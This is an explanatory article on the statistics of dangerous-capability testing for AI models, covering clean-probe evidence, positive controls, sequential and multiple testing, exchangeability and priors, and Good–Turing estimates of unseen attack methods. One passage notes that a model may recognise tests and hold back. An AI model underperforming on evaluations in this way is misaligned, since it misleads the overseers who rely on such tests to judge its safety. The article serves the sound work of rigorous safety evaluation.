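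Car makers face the same problem. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) examined how the industry's safety standard converts an acceptable accident rate into a required amount of test driving. The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. If it is applied to highly automated cars in the same way as to simpler driver assistance, the required amount of driving is infeasible. The researchers reviewed the known ways of reducing this requirement and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road tests.

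### What changes if the safe model never succeeds

Kaur compares $p$ with $p/2$, which suits the question of whether a new model misbehaves less often than an old one. Someone worried about a dangerous capability usually wants to know whether the model has it at all, so the natural comparison is $p$ with zero.

Setting $r$ to zero makes little difference to the value of a clean result. The likelihood ratio becomes $(1-p)^n$, and a given shift in the odds takes half as many probes. At a 1% rate, cutting the odds to a tenth still takes 230 clean probes, down from 458, so ruling out rare capabilities remains impractical.

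The value of a success changes completely. If both models sometimes succeed, one success is ambiguous. Kaur finds the rate at which one success and a clean result carry equal weight:

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

Suppose we run 520 probes and the safer hypothesis puts the success rate at half the worrying rate ($r = 1/2$). If the worrying rate is 0.13%, a single success is as strong as evidence for the worrying hypothesis as a clean result is for the safer one. The single success is stronger evidence than the clean result at lower worrying rates and weaker at higher ones. At 0.27%, one success in 520 favours neither hypothesis. Above that, it favours the safer one, because the worrying rate would be expected to produce more successes.

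If the safe model succeeds a tenth as often as the worrying one, instead of half as often, the crossing rate rises to 0.25%. If the safe model never succeeds, there is no crossing, because one genuine success rules out a rate of zero. The crossing rate therefore gives no reason to discount a reproducible success on a weapons task.

Kaur treats capability separately and says that a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is". Taken literally, this is wrong for any model with a fixed success rate above zero. If a capable model succeeds on 0.1% of probes, it has a 37% chance of no successes in 1,000 probes and less than a 0.01% chance of none in 10,000. The claim holds if the expected number of successes, $np$, is far below one.

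It also holds if the capability appears only under some form of elicitation that the evaluator never uses. The success rate on these probes is then exactly zero, and repeating them can't help. Since an evaluator rarely knows whether this is so, the sensible course is to give it a probability $w$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result becomes

$$w + (1-w)(1-p)^n$$

and can never fall below $w$. Say that $w$ is 20%, and that the capability would otherwise show up on 5% of probes. An evaluator who starts at 50% is down to 19% after 59 clean probes. After 299 the figure is 17%, and no number of further probes of this kind will lower it. At that point the only thing worth buying is a different way of testing.

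### Better probes instead of more probes

Because the success rate depends on elicitation as well as on the model, Kaur replaces it with two detection rates. One, $q_1$, is the probability that the procedure produces a success if the model is dangerous. The other, $q_0$, is the probability that it does so if the model is safe, perhaps through a grading error or because the task was too easy to require the dangerous ability. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Each clean trial then contributes

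$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. If a dangerous model instead succeeds on 0.1% of prompts from a fixed list, and a safe one half as often, about 4,400 prompts must all fail to lower the odds by the same factor. These rates are hypothetical. The comparison also leaves out cost, which affects which test is the better choice. A campaign might occupy an expert for weeks, while 4,400 automated prompts might run overnight.

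A high attack success rate does not make a campaign informative. If it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns together contribute 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the campaign that separates the two well. A campaign counts as one trial even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer. A second trial requires another operator to start again without the first one's notes.

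The two tests of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, with success rates of 5% and 71%, show how better elicitation reduces the number of probes needed. Suppose an evaluator tests another model of the same ability and treats the tasks as independent. With the weaker set-up, the evaluator would need 59 probes to have less than a 5% chance of missing the ability because the model failed every one. With the stronger set-up, three probes would be enough.

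The evaluator doesn't yet know whether the model under test is dangerous, so they have to measure $q_1$ on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the procedure often misses the capability in the control, a clean result on the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

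A few runs on a control are not enough to establish that a procedure is reliable. If ten campaigns out of ten succeed against the control, the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is only 74%. With $q_1$ at 74% and $q_0$ at 10%, one failed campaign against a new model lowers a 50% probability to 22%. Setting $q_1$ at 100% would instead make that failure conclusive.

The control must also resemble the model under test. A developer might train a control to display the capability openly, while the new model recognises tests and holds back. The measured $q_1$ is then too high, and a clean result is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than the formula implies. Some thresholds may have no control. No expert on Anthropic's panels has yet rated a model as matching a world-leading specialist, so the company has no model on which to check how often its experts would recognise that level of ability. It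 could try the procedure on human specialists, though a specialist and a model may fail in different ways.

### The chance of clearing a safe model

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi establish the absence of a capability with a one-sided test. Policy sets an unacceptable success rate, $p_0$. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at least $p_0$, and rejects that assumption only if a model at $p_0$ would have at most, say, a 5% chance of so few successes. If there are no successes in $n$ probes, the condition is $(1-p_0)^n \leq 0.05$, which again gives the rule of three.

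A strict test may also fail models that are safe. The test's power is the probability that it clears a model whose rate is below $p_0$. Suppose $p_0$ is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%. If the evaluator runs 59 probes and tolerates no successes, the model has a 45% chance of failing. With more probes, the evaluator can tolerate a few successes without becoming more likely to clear a model whose true rate is 5%.

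| Probes | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 5% | Chance of clearing a model at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

Tolerating successes makes sense only if policy is about how often the model succeeds, and not about whether it can succeed at all.

Kaur's audit of eight public test suites is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that several well-known negative results were underpowered. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items. Comparing two models is harder. AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed these success rates,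 so the percentages show what suites of these sizes can detect, not how any actual model behaves.

Readers often can't do such calculations themselves. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, would have evaluators justify their sample size and state the smallest effect they could have detected. It would also have them explain how they dealt with early stopping and testing many things at once, both of which can undermine a result that looks sound.

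### Stopping early

Suppose an evaluator plans to run 59 probes and clear the model if none succeeds. One succeeds, so the evaluator runs 34 more, for a total of 93, and applies the second row of the table above. If the model doesn't pass that rule either, the evaluator continues to a total of 124 probes and applies the third row. Each rule alone would clear a model with a true success rate of 5% no more than 5% of the time. Used in sequence, the rules clear it 9% of the time, because it has three chances to pass by luck.

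The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows an evaluator to look after every probe without this problem. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) sets out the formula for a comparison between an unacceptable rate $p_0$ and a lower rate $p_1$. After $n$ probes with $k$ successes, the evaluator computes

$$L_n = k \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-k)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

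The evaluator keeps a running total, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of success rate $p_1$ to success rate $p_0$. With $p_0$ at 5% and $p_1$ at 1%, each clean probe adds 0.041 and each success subtracts 1.61, which offsets about 39 clean probes. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the evaluator clears the model when the total reaches 2.94, fails it at −2.94, and otherwise runs another probe. The evaluator would therefore clear the model if the first 72 probes were all clean, or fail it after two successes in the first eight.

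A model whose true rate is 1% needs roughly 110 probes on average, about 40% fewer than the 181 in the smallest fixed plan with error rates this low (the last row of the table). Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar figure for the largest average saving from their sequential procedure when the capability is absent. An individual run can still take more than 181 probes, so an evaluator with a fixed deadline can't count on the saving.

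Wald's test assumes that every probe has the same success rate, but red teamers usually pick their next attempt based on what worked before. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a more flexible method based on e-values. An e-value is a running score designed so that its average would be at most 1 if the model were at or above the unacceptable rate. In that case, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor can therefore choose tests freely, stop at any time, and clear the model if the score reaches 20.

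Evaluators may instead want a precise estimate of the success rate, without any particular threshold in mind. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents AISI software that stops testing once the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have cut between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The probes must be exchangeable and come in random order.

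Dangerous capabilities are a hard case for this approach because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow range near zero, even though the model might succeed once in several hundred attempts. For models that appear to succeed less than 1% of the time, the software therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is. With independent probes and no successes, this delays stopping from about 70 probes to about 350 at the settings in the trials. The savings in the nine trials don't show how the approach performs at such low rates, because the lowest success rate was about 5% and the safeguard was never triggered. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

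### Testing for several capabilities

The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of dangerous capabilities a developer tests for. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false rejection, which here means clearing a model on a capability that it has at the unacceptable rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% standard. With $p_0$ at 5%, this raises the required clean run from 59 probes to 104 per capability, which is less than double.

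Whether a correction is needed depends on what the developer claims. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that the combined error rate applies to a joint claim about the whole family of hypotheses, not to the individual claims. A developer that publishes ten separate clearances and wants all of them to be right should still correct for the number of tests.

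But if the developer releases a model only when it passes all ten tests, no correction is necessary. A model that is dangerous in even one respect would have to pass the test for it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide Simes's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. In its basic form, it tests the hypothesis that the model is at or above the unacceptable rate on every capability. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the model is below the rate on at least one capability, so it could still be at or above the rate on the other nine.

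If a model must pass every test, even a safe one will often fail. Suppose the model's true success rate is 1% on all ten capabilities, and each test consists of 93 probes with one success allowed. The model passes any one test 76% of the time, but it passes all ten only 7% of the time. With 181 probes per test and four successes allowed, it passes all ten 69% of the time, but the total number of probes rises from 930 to 1,810.

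## What does it mean to treat probes as interchangeable?

An evaluator usually wants to use results to predict the outcomes of probes that nobody has run. Independence alone doesn't allow this. If an evaluator treats all results as independent of one another, fifty failures don't change the chance of success on the fifty-first probe. In *Modelling*, a chapter of a textbook on Bayesian statistics, Bernardo and Smith (2000) conclude that nobody can learn from experience under this assumption. The binomial calculations avoid the problem because they treat results as independent only given the success rate, which the evaluator doesn't know.

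Exchangeability captures this situation without mentioning a rate. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model succeeds on probe $i$ and 0 if it fails. The results are exchangeable if, for every way $\sigma$ of reordering them,

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=P(X_1=x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,X_n=x_{\sigma(n)})$$

If exactly one of three probes succeeds, for example, the success must be equally likely to come first, second or third. The condition doesn't determine how likely exactly one success is, or how that likelihood compares with that of three successes or none.

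Probes can be exchangeable without being independent, although independent probes with a common success rate are always exchangeable. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives an example. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. The order of the results doesn't change their probability, but one head raises the chance of another from 50% to 62.5%, and three heads in a row raise it to 73%. The tosses don't affect each other, but each is evidence about which coin it is, so they are dependent only in the observer's beliefs. Fortini and Petrone (2024) similarly explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that, for de Finetti, exchangeability describes what someone knows rather than a physical property of the thing observed.

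### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in 1929 that every unlimited exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no results works like the coin. The probability of any particular sequence with $k$ successes in $n$ probes must take the form

$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p)$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over possible success rates. An evaluator who accepts the symmetry therefore has to reason as if the model had a fixed, unknown rate $p$, with $\mu$ as the prior and the probes independent once $p$ is given. Results update $\mu$ by Bayes' rule, and the updated $\mu$ gives predictions about untried probes.

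De Finetti's theorem can fail for a short sequence. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with two items. Suppose a colleague picks one task that the model can do and one that it can't, and doesn't say which is which. Both orders are equally likely, so the results are exchangeable. But success on one task guarantees failure on the other, which couldn't happen if the results were independent with the same unknown success rate.

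In practice, an evaluator with a large pool of probes can treat them as independent draws at an unknown rate. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that, for $k$ yes-or-no probes from an exchangeable pool of $N$, doing so changes the probability of any outcome by at most $4k/N$. For 50 of the 81 million four-digit multiplication problems, that is less than three in a million. For 50 probes from a pool of 1,000, the bound is 0.2, which is too loose to be very reassuring.

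### Fifty clean probes

Suppose the evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely. After $k$ successes in $n$ probes, the chance of success on the next one is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 50 clean probes it gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) gives the general version, $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$, which follows from any beta prior. The numbers $a$ and $b$ work like successes and failures that the evaluator had counted before starting, and the uniform prior sets both to 1.

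The chance of at least one success in the next 50 probes is much higher. After 50 clean results, the updated density for the rate is $51(1-p)^{50}$, so the chance that $m$ further probes are all clean is

$$\int_0^1 51(1-p)^{50}(1-p)^m\,dp=\frac{51}{51+m}$$

For $m=50$ this is 51/101, which leaves a chance of 50/101, or about 49.5%, of at least one success.

Both figures are right because one is for the next probe and the other is for the next 50. The chance of at least one probe not being clean grows with the number of probes, but more slowly than it would at a fixed rate of 1/52, because each further clean probe would lower the evaluator's estimate. The chance that the next probe is clean is 51/52. For the one after, it is 52/53 if the earlier ones were clean, and so on up to 100/101 for the fiftieth. The product of these fractions simplifies to 51/101, which is the chance that all 50 are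 clean.

| Further probes | Chance of at least one success, rate unknown | The same, if the rate were known to be 1/52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| 50 | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 90.7% | 99.99% |

As the last row shows, an evaluator who replaces the unknown rate with a single best estimate would think a run of 500 more clean probes almost impossible, when its chance is actually about 9%.

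Which figure matters depends on how many attempts people will make. The 1.9% applies to a single attempt, while the figures further down the table are more relevant to a developer whose model will get thousands of similar requests. With a uniform prior, $n$ clean probes leave an even chance of at least one success in the next $n+1$, however large $n$ is. A prior that gave some probability to a rate of exactly zero would lower these figures.

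Anyone who uses the rule of succession assumes that the probes are exchangeable. If ten probes in 100 succeed, only that count may affect the next prediction, not whether the successes came early or late, or whether all ten were chemistry questions. An evaluator who would raise the forecast for the next chemistry question after learning that all ten successes were in chemistry does not believe that the probes are exchangeable. Huttegger, setting out de Finetti's view, says that people who use such a rule while denying its assumptions are inconsistent.

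### Why a benchmark score is easier to estimate than a capability

More probes reduce some of the uncertainty in a score but not all of it. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, split the gap between a score $f$ and its expected value into two parts:

$$f-E[f]=\underbrace{f-E[f\mid\Theta]}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{E[f\mid\Theta]-E[f]}_{\text{variation in the underlying rate}}$$

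Here $\Theta$ stands for the underlying success rate. Suppose a model's rate varies from subject to subject around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the evaluator tests one subject with 2,000 questions. Sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and 8,000 questions would halve it. But the extra questions only improve the estimate for that subject, and don't show how far its rate lies from the average across subjects, so the 5-point uncertainty about that average remains.

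Repeating the same tasks also reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In an example with 20 tasks, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that the correct margin of error still includes the uncertainty from having only 20, no matter how many times they are repeated.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They tested six small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Performance varied widely between subjects. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 39% on its worst subject and 95% on its best.

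They assumed that subjects were exchangeable within each of four broad domains, such as the humanities, and that questions within a subject shared one success rate. If so, results within a group should never be negatively correlated. They couldn't check individual pairs of questions because each model had answered each question only once. Instead, they split every subject's questions into random halves 500 times and checked whether subjects that were easy in one half were also easy in the other. The average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 across the models and domains, so the differences between subjects were not just noise. These positive correlations don't prove the assumption, though negative ones would have counted against it.

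The margins in the table are for 95% confidence, in percentage points.

| Model | Average score across subjects | Margin if all questions are independent | Margin allowing for differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 0.82 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 0.83 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 0.82 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 0.82 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 0.75 | 5.26 |
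| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 0.72 | 4.70 |

The wider margins are four to seven times as large, partly because Lin and colleagues used a cautious bound for the last column and the usual approximation for the one before it. But treating the 57 subject scores as the sample and applying the usual approximation still gives margins of 2.5 to 4.4 points, so most of the increase comes from real differences between subjects. Even the wider margins leave out some uncertainty, because Lin and colleagues had to use the same 57 subjects to estimate how much subjects vary.

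Estimating the score on the 14,042 questions themselves is a much easier problem. If an evaluator runs a random subset of $n$ out of $N$ questions, the underlying rate affects the subset's score and the full score equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only sampling error is left, and with 95% confidence the two scores differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{2nN}\ln 40}$$

The bound is 4.14 points for 1,000 questions and 1.54 points for 5,000, which is about 36% of the full test. It is conservative, since for each of the six models, 95% of random subsets of 5,000 questions gave a score within about 1.1 points of the full score.

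This guarantee doesn't depend on the questions being alike, because the evaluator creates the symmetry by choosing them at random. Lin and colleagues quote an older bound, which Serfling proved in 1974 for random draws from any fixed list, and it also gives 1.54 points for 5,000 questions.

No complete list of questions exists for a dangerous capability. The evaluator wants to know about subjects and methods outside the battery, so the variation between them doesn't cancel. Even a perfect estimate of the score would not remove the wider margin, which covers only subjects that resemble the 57 in the test. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) uses "projectibility" for whether an extension from observed to unobserved cases is warranted. He argues that a series of such extensions can fail even when each one is sound. Exchangeability supports only extending results from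 tried probes to untried ones of the same kind.

### Interchangeable only within a family

Bernardo and Smith give an example in which full exchangeability is too strong an assumption. Someone alternately tosses a metal drawing pin and a plastic-coated one and records which way up they land. The order of each pin's tosses doesn't matter, but few people would treat a result from one pin as interchangeable with a result from the other. Treating results as interchangeable only within each pin's tosses is called partial exchangeability. For a battery of probes, it means that probes are interchangeable within a family but not between families.

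De Finetti also proved a version of his theorem for this case. Each family has its own unknown rate, and the evaluator needs a joint prior over these rates. That prior determines how much a result in one family affects predictions in another.

Suppose a model has failed 50 hacking probes and 5 virology probes, and the evaluator wants the chance of success on the next virology probe. If both families share one success rate with a uniform prior, the chance is 1/57, or 1.8%. If the rates are unrelated and each has a uniform prior, the hacking results are irrelevant and the chance is 1/7, or 14%, about eight times as high. An evaluator who began with even odds on these two possibilities would now assign 85% probability to a shared rate, because failing every probe in both families is more likely if the rate is shared. That evaluator would estimate the chance of success at 3.7%.

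An evaluator who assumes partial exchangeability must therefore sort the probes into families and decide how the families' success rates are related. Families that are too broad hide important differences between probes, but if every probe is its own family and the rates are unrelated, the result of one probe can't be used to predict the result of another.

Statisticians often use the data to help decide how much information to share between tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers fitted some statistical models that treated the five laboratory tasks separately and others that shared information between them. They chose one that shared information, after comparing how well the models predicted results left out of the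 fit. With only five tasks, though, the data provide little evidence about how different a sixth might be.

### When some probes are harder than others

Weighted exchangeability allows for known differences between individual probes. Barber and colleagues define it as a joint probability that becomes symmetric once one divides out a known weight for each result:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\lambda_1(x_1)\cdots\lambda_n(x_n)\;g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

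Here reordering does not change $g$. In the simplest case there is one unknown baseline rate, and each probe multiplies the odds of success by its own factor, $w_i=\lambda_i(1)/\lambda_i(0)$. If the baseline rate is 50%, a hard probe with a factor of 1/4 has a success rate of 20%. An evaluator can then combine easy and hard probes without treating a failure on an easy probe as the same evidence as a failure on a hard one.

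The evaluator has to know these factors before seeing the results. The evaluator could estimate them from older models, but only by assuming that the tasks have the same relative difficulty for the new model.

De Finetti's theorem doesn't always hold under this weighting. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A model with a baseline rate of 50% would have a 42% chance of failing every probe in an endless battery, because the later probes are so hard that failing them reveals almost nothing. For yes-or-no results, *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) cites an exact condition for the theorem to hold. When all the factors are below 1, they must add up to infinity, so an evaluator can't make up for a lack of informative probes by adding ones that get harder too quickly.

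### Does a rational evaluator have to accept the symmetry?

In his early work, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that anyone with no evidence that order mattered was rationally required to assume exchangeability. De Finetti disagreed. As Huttegger explains, he saw exchangeability as a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation, so ignorance can't justify it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that an ideally rational person would have exchangeable beliefs. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, he imagines 20 coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. Most people would expect heads next. Someone with an exchangeable prior must make the same prediction as they would after any other sequence with ten heads and ten tails. If that prior is uniform, they give heads a chance of exactly 50%.

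Ignoring patterns can lead to large errors. Suppose someone gives perfect alternation, starting with heads, a prior probability of one in a million, and otherwise uses the uniform prior. The uniform prior gives the first 20 tosses of this pattern a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so after seeing them, the person's probability for alternation is about 80%. Someone who had ruled the pattern out could never notice it. Schwarz thinks a rational person should give some credence to many kinds of pattern, and no single symmetry fits them all, so assuming a weaker symmetry doesn't solve the problem in general.

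To repair this, Schwarz suggests giving a limited set of definite patterns their own probabilities and assuming exchangeability only if none of them holds. He also defends exchangeability on more practical grounds in *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz, 2025). Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences, and nobody could store a separate probability for each. A beta distribution needs only two numbers, and updating it means adding 1 to one of them. On this view, people with limited memory and time can hardly avoid assuming some symmetry of this kind, even if an ideal reasoner would not.

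An evaluator can deal with some patterns by shuffling the battery, so that a probe's position carries no information. But shuffling can't make the tested probes resemble those outside the battery. An evaluator who gives any weight to the possibility that the model fails only on the battery can't treat tested and untested probes as exchangeable.

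## What should be expected of a kind of probe never run before?

Even when an evaluator has good reason to treat probes as exchangeable, the forecast for an untried probe depends on the prior as well as the results. After 50 clean probes, the uniform prior gives a 1.9% chance that the next one succeeds. Other beta priors give quite different forecasts from the same results.

| Prior on the success rate | Average rate before testing | Chance of success on the next probe | Chance of at least one success in the next 50 |
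|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 50% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.0% | 29% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.2% | 7% |

Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, is a common default that puts extra weight on rates near 0 and 1. Beta(0.1, 0.9) suits someone who expects most success rates to be tiny, since it puts about half its probability on rates below one in a thousand.

People with different priors usually come to agree as data accumulate. If 10 probes in 100 had succeeded, the uniform prior would give 10.8% for the next one and Beta(0.1, 0.9) would give 10.0%. If all $n$ probes come back clean, the forecast from a Beta($a$, $b$) prior is $a/(n+a+b)$. There are no successes to add to $a$, so forecasts continue to differ roughly in proportion to $a$, however many probes are run. The uniform forecast is about ten times the Beta(0.1, 0.9) forecast after both 50 and 50,000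 clean probes. After 50,000, both forecasts are tiny, so the disagreement matters only to someone who cares about very low rates.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a paper on driverless cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against choosing a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. The extra assumptions in such a prior may do no harm when there are plenty of data, but they can largely decide the answer when a car has had few or no accidents.

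### When the capability may be absent

None of these priors gives any probability to a success rate of exactly zero. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a probability $\alpha$ that the model lacks the capability altogether. After $n$ clean probes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{absent}\mid n\text{ clean})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,E[(1-p)^n]}$$

The expectation $E$ averages over the success rates the model might have if the capability is present. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% and $n$ is 50. If those rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a model with the capability has a 1/51 chance of a clean result, and seeing one raises belief that the capability is absent to 98%. If they follow Beta(0.1, 0.9), that chance is 63%, and the belief rises only to about 61%.

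Two evaluators may start with the same belief about whether a model has a dangerous capability and see it fail the same 50 probes. The evaluator who expected such probes to usually reveal the capability if the model had it learns much more from those failures than the one who expected them to usually miss it.

The two evaluators give the next probe similar chances of success, 0.04% and 0.08%. Their forecasts differ far more over the next 10,000 attempts, where the first puts the chance of at least one success at 1.9% and the second puts it at 16%.

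Some of the second evaluator's remaining doubt may not matter in practice. The evaluator still assigns a 39% probability to the capability being present, but about 24 of those percentage points are for success rates below one in 10,000. Whether such a rate counts as having the capability depends on how often people will try and whether they can recognise a success. An evaluator who reports a belief in "absence" should therefore say what rate would count as presence.

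The clean probes can't show which of the two expectations was right, but a positive control can help. If models known to have the capability succeed on a third of the probes, Beta(0.1, 0.9) is hard to defend for a similar model under the same elicitation.

### A fifth family

Suppose the evaluator has run 50 clean probes in each of four families: chemistry, virology, fraud and network intrusion. The next probe will come from a fifth family, attacks on industrial control systems. If all 200 results are interchangeable with the new one, the rule of succession gives a chance of success of 1/202, or 0.5%. If each family counts as one observation, there are only four, and the rule gives 1/6, or 17%.

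These fractions can easily mislead because they may describe different events. The 1/6 is the chance of success on the next probe only if the model can do either every task in a family or none. An evaluator might instead record a success for a family if any of its 50 probes succeeds. Then 1/6 is the chance of at least one success in 50 new probes. The pooled calculation gives a chance of 50/251 for that event, or about 20%, which is higher than 1/6.

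A hierarchical prior offers a middle course between pooling everything and counting families. It assumes that the families' success rates come from one shared distribution, such as

$$p_j\sim\text{Beta}(\mu s,\,(1-\mu)s)$$

where $p_j$ is the rate in family $j$, $\mu$ is the average across families and $s$ controls how alike they are. When $s$ is very large, every family has nearly the same rate. When $s$ is close to zero, each rate is close to either 0 or 1. The table gives the forecast for the first probe in the fifth family, using a uniform prior on $\mu$.

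| Similarity of families, $s$ | Chance of success on the first probe |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (all-or-nothing) | 16.7% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| Unlimited (one shared rate) | 0.5% |

Statisticians can estimate $s$ when results differ between families, but four clean families give almost no sign of how their rates differ. Updating on them can produce false confidence. An evaluator who starts with a uniform prior on $\mu$ and even odds between all-or-nothing families and one shared rate will end up 98% sure that families are all-or-nothing. This is because four clean families have a probability of 1/5 if families are all-or-nothing, but 1/201 if all 200 probes share one rate. The results mainly show that the average is low, and the evaluator's confidence about similarity comes from the prior.

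Evidence about $s$ has to come from models that sometimes succeed. The wide gaps Lin and colleagues found between general-knowledge subjects are a reason to avoid the bottom of the table, but the spread among school and university subjects may be a poor guide to the spread among dangerous tasks. The fifth family must also be typical of the group, and it may not be if the evaluator began with the four families that were easiest to test.

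### Kinds that nobody has listed

An evaluator can at least name industrial control systems, but estimating how much the list leaves out is harder. Alan Turing found a formula for this while working on the Enigma code in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details.

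The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

$$\widehat{M}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose red teamers have made 200 successful attacks on a model and sorted them by method, and 12 of the methods occur only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will use a new method is 12/200, or 6%.

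This works because an attack picked at random from the 200 uses a method not found among the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 whose method occurs once. On average, the formula therefore gives exactly the right answer for a sample of 199 attacks.

Good–Turing requires observations that are independent draws from whatever the evaluator wants to predict, and a planned battery doesn't provide them. For the battery of four families, Good–Turing would give a zero chance of meeting a new family only because the evaluator chose to run 50 probes in each, which left no family with only one probe. If the battery is clean, there are also no successful attacks to sort.

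Records of actual use are more suitable. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to deployed machine-learning systems, and extends it from situations never seen to those seen too rarely to support reliable performance. An evaluator can use such an estimate to judge how much use falls outside the tested kinds, but not whether the model would succeed in those cases.

The estimate also depends on how finely attacks are divided into methods. It approaches 100% if every small change of wording counts as a new method, because nearly all methods then occur once, and it is zero if all attacks count as one method. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing to model outputs and groups texts by their form. Because this counts paraphrases as different, the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

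One guarantee holds for every distribution. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states it, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points with 1,000 observations and half a point with a million. Half a point sounds precise, but it is no help if unseen attack methods have a total probability of 0.1% and the evaluator needs to know whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%.

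For small probabilities, the relevant error is the error relative to the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator, including Good–Turing, can make this relative error reliably small for every distribution, even with unlimited data. They start with kinds whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They then split each kind after the first into two parts, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters, and leave open which part gets more.

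Two distributions built this way can produce identical samples, even though the unseen kinds are 1.4 times as probable under one as under the other. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it returns the same estimate for both and must be wrong about at least one. The chance of such a sample stays above a fixed level as samples get larger.

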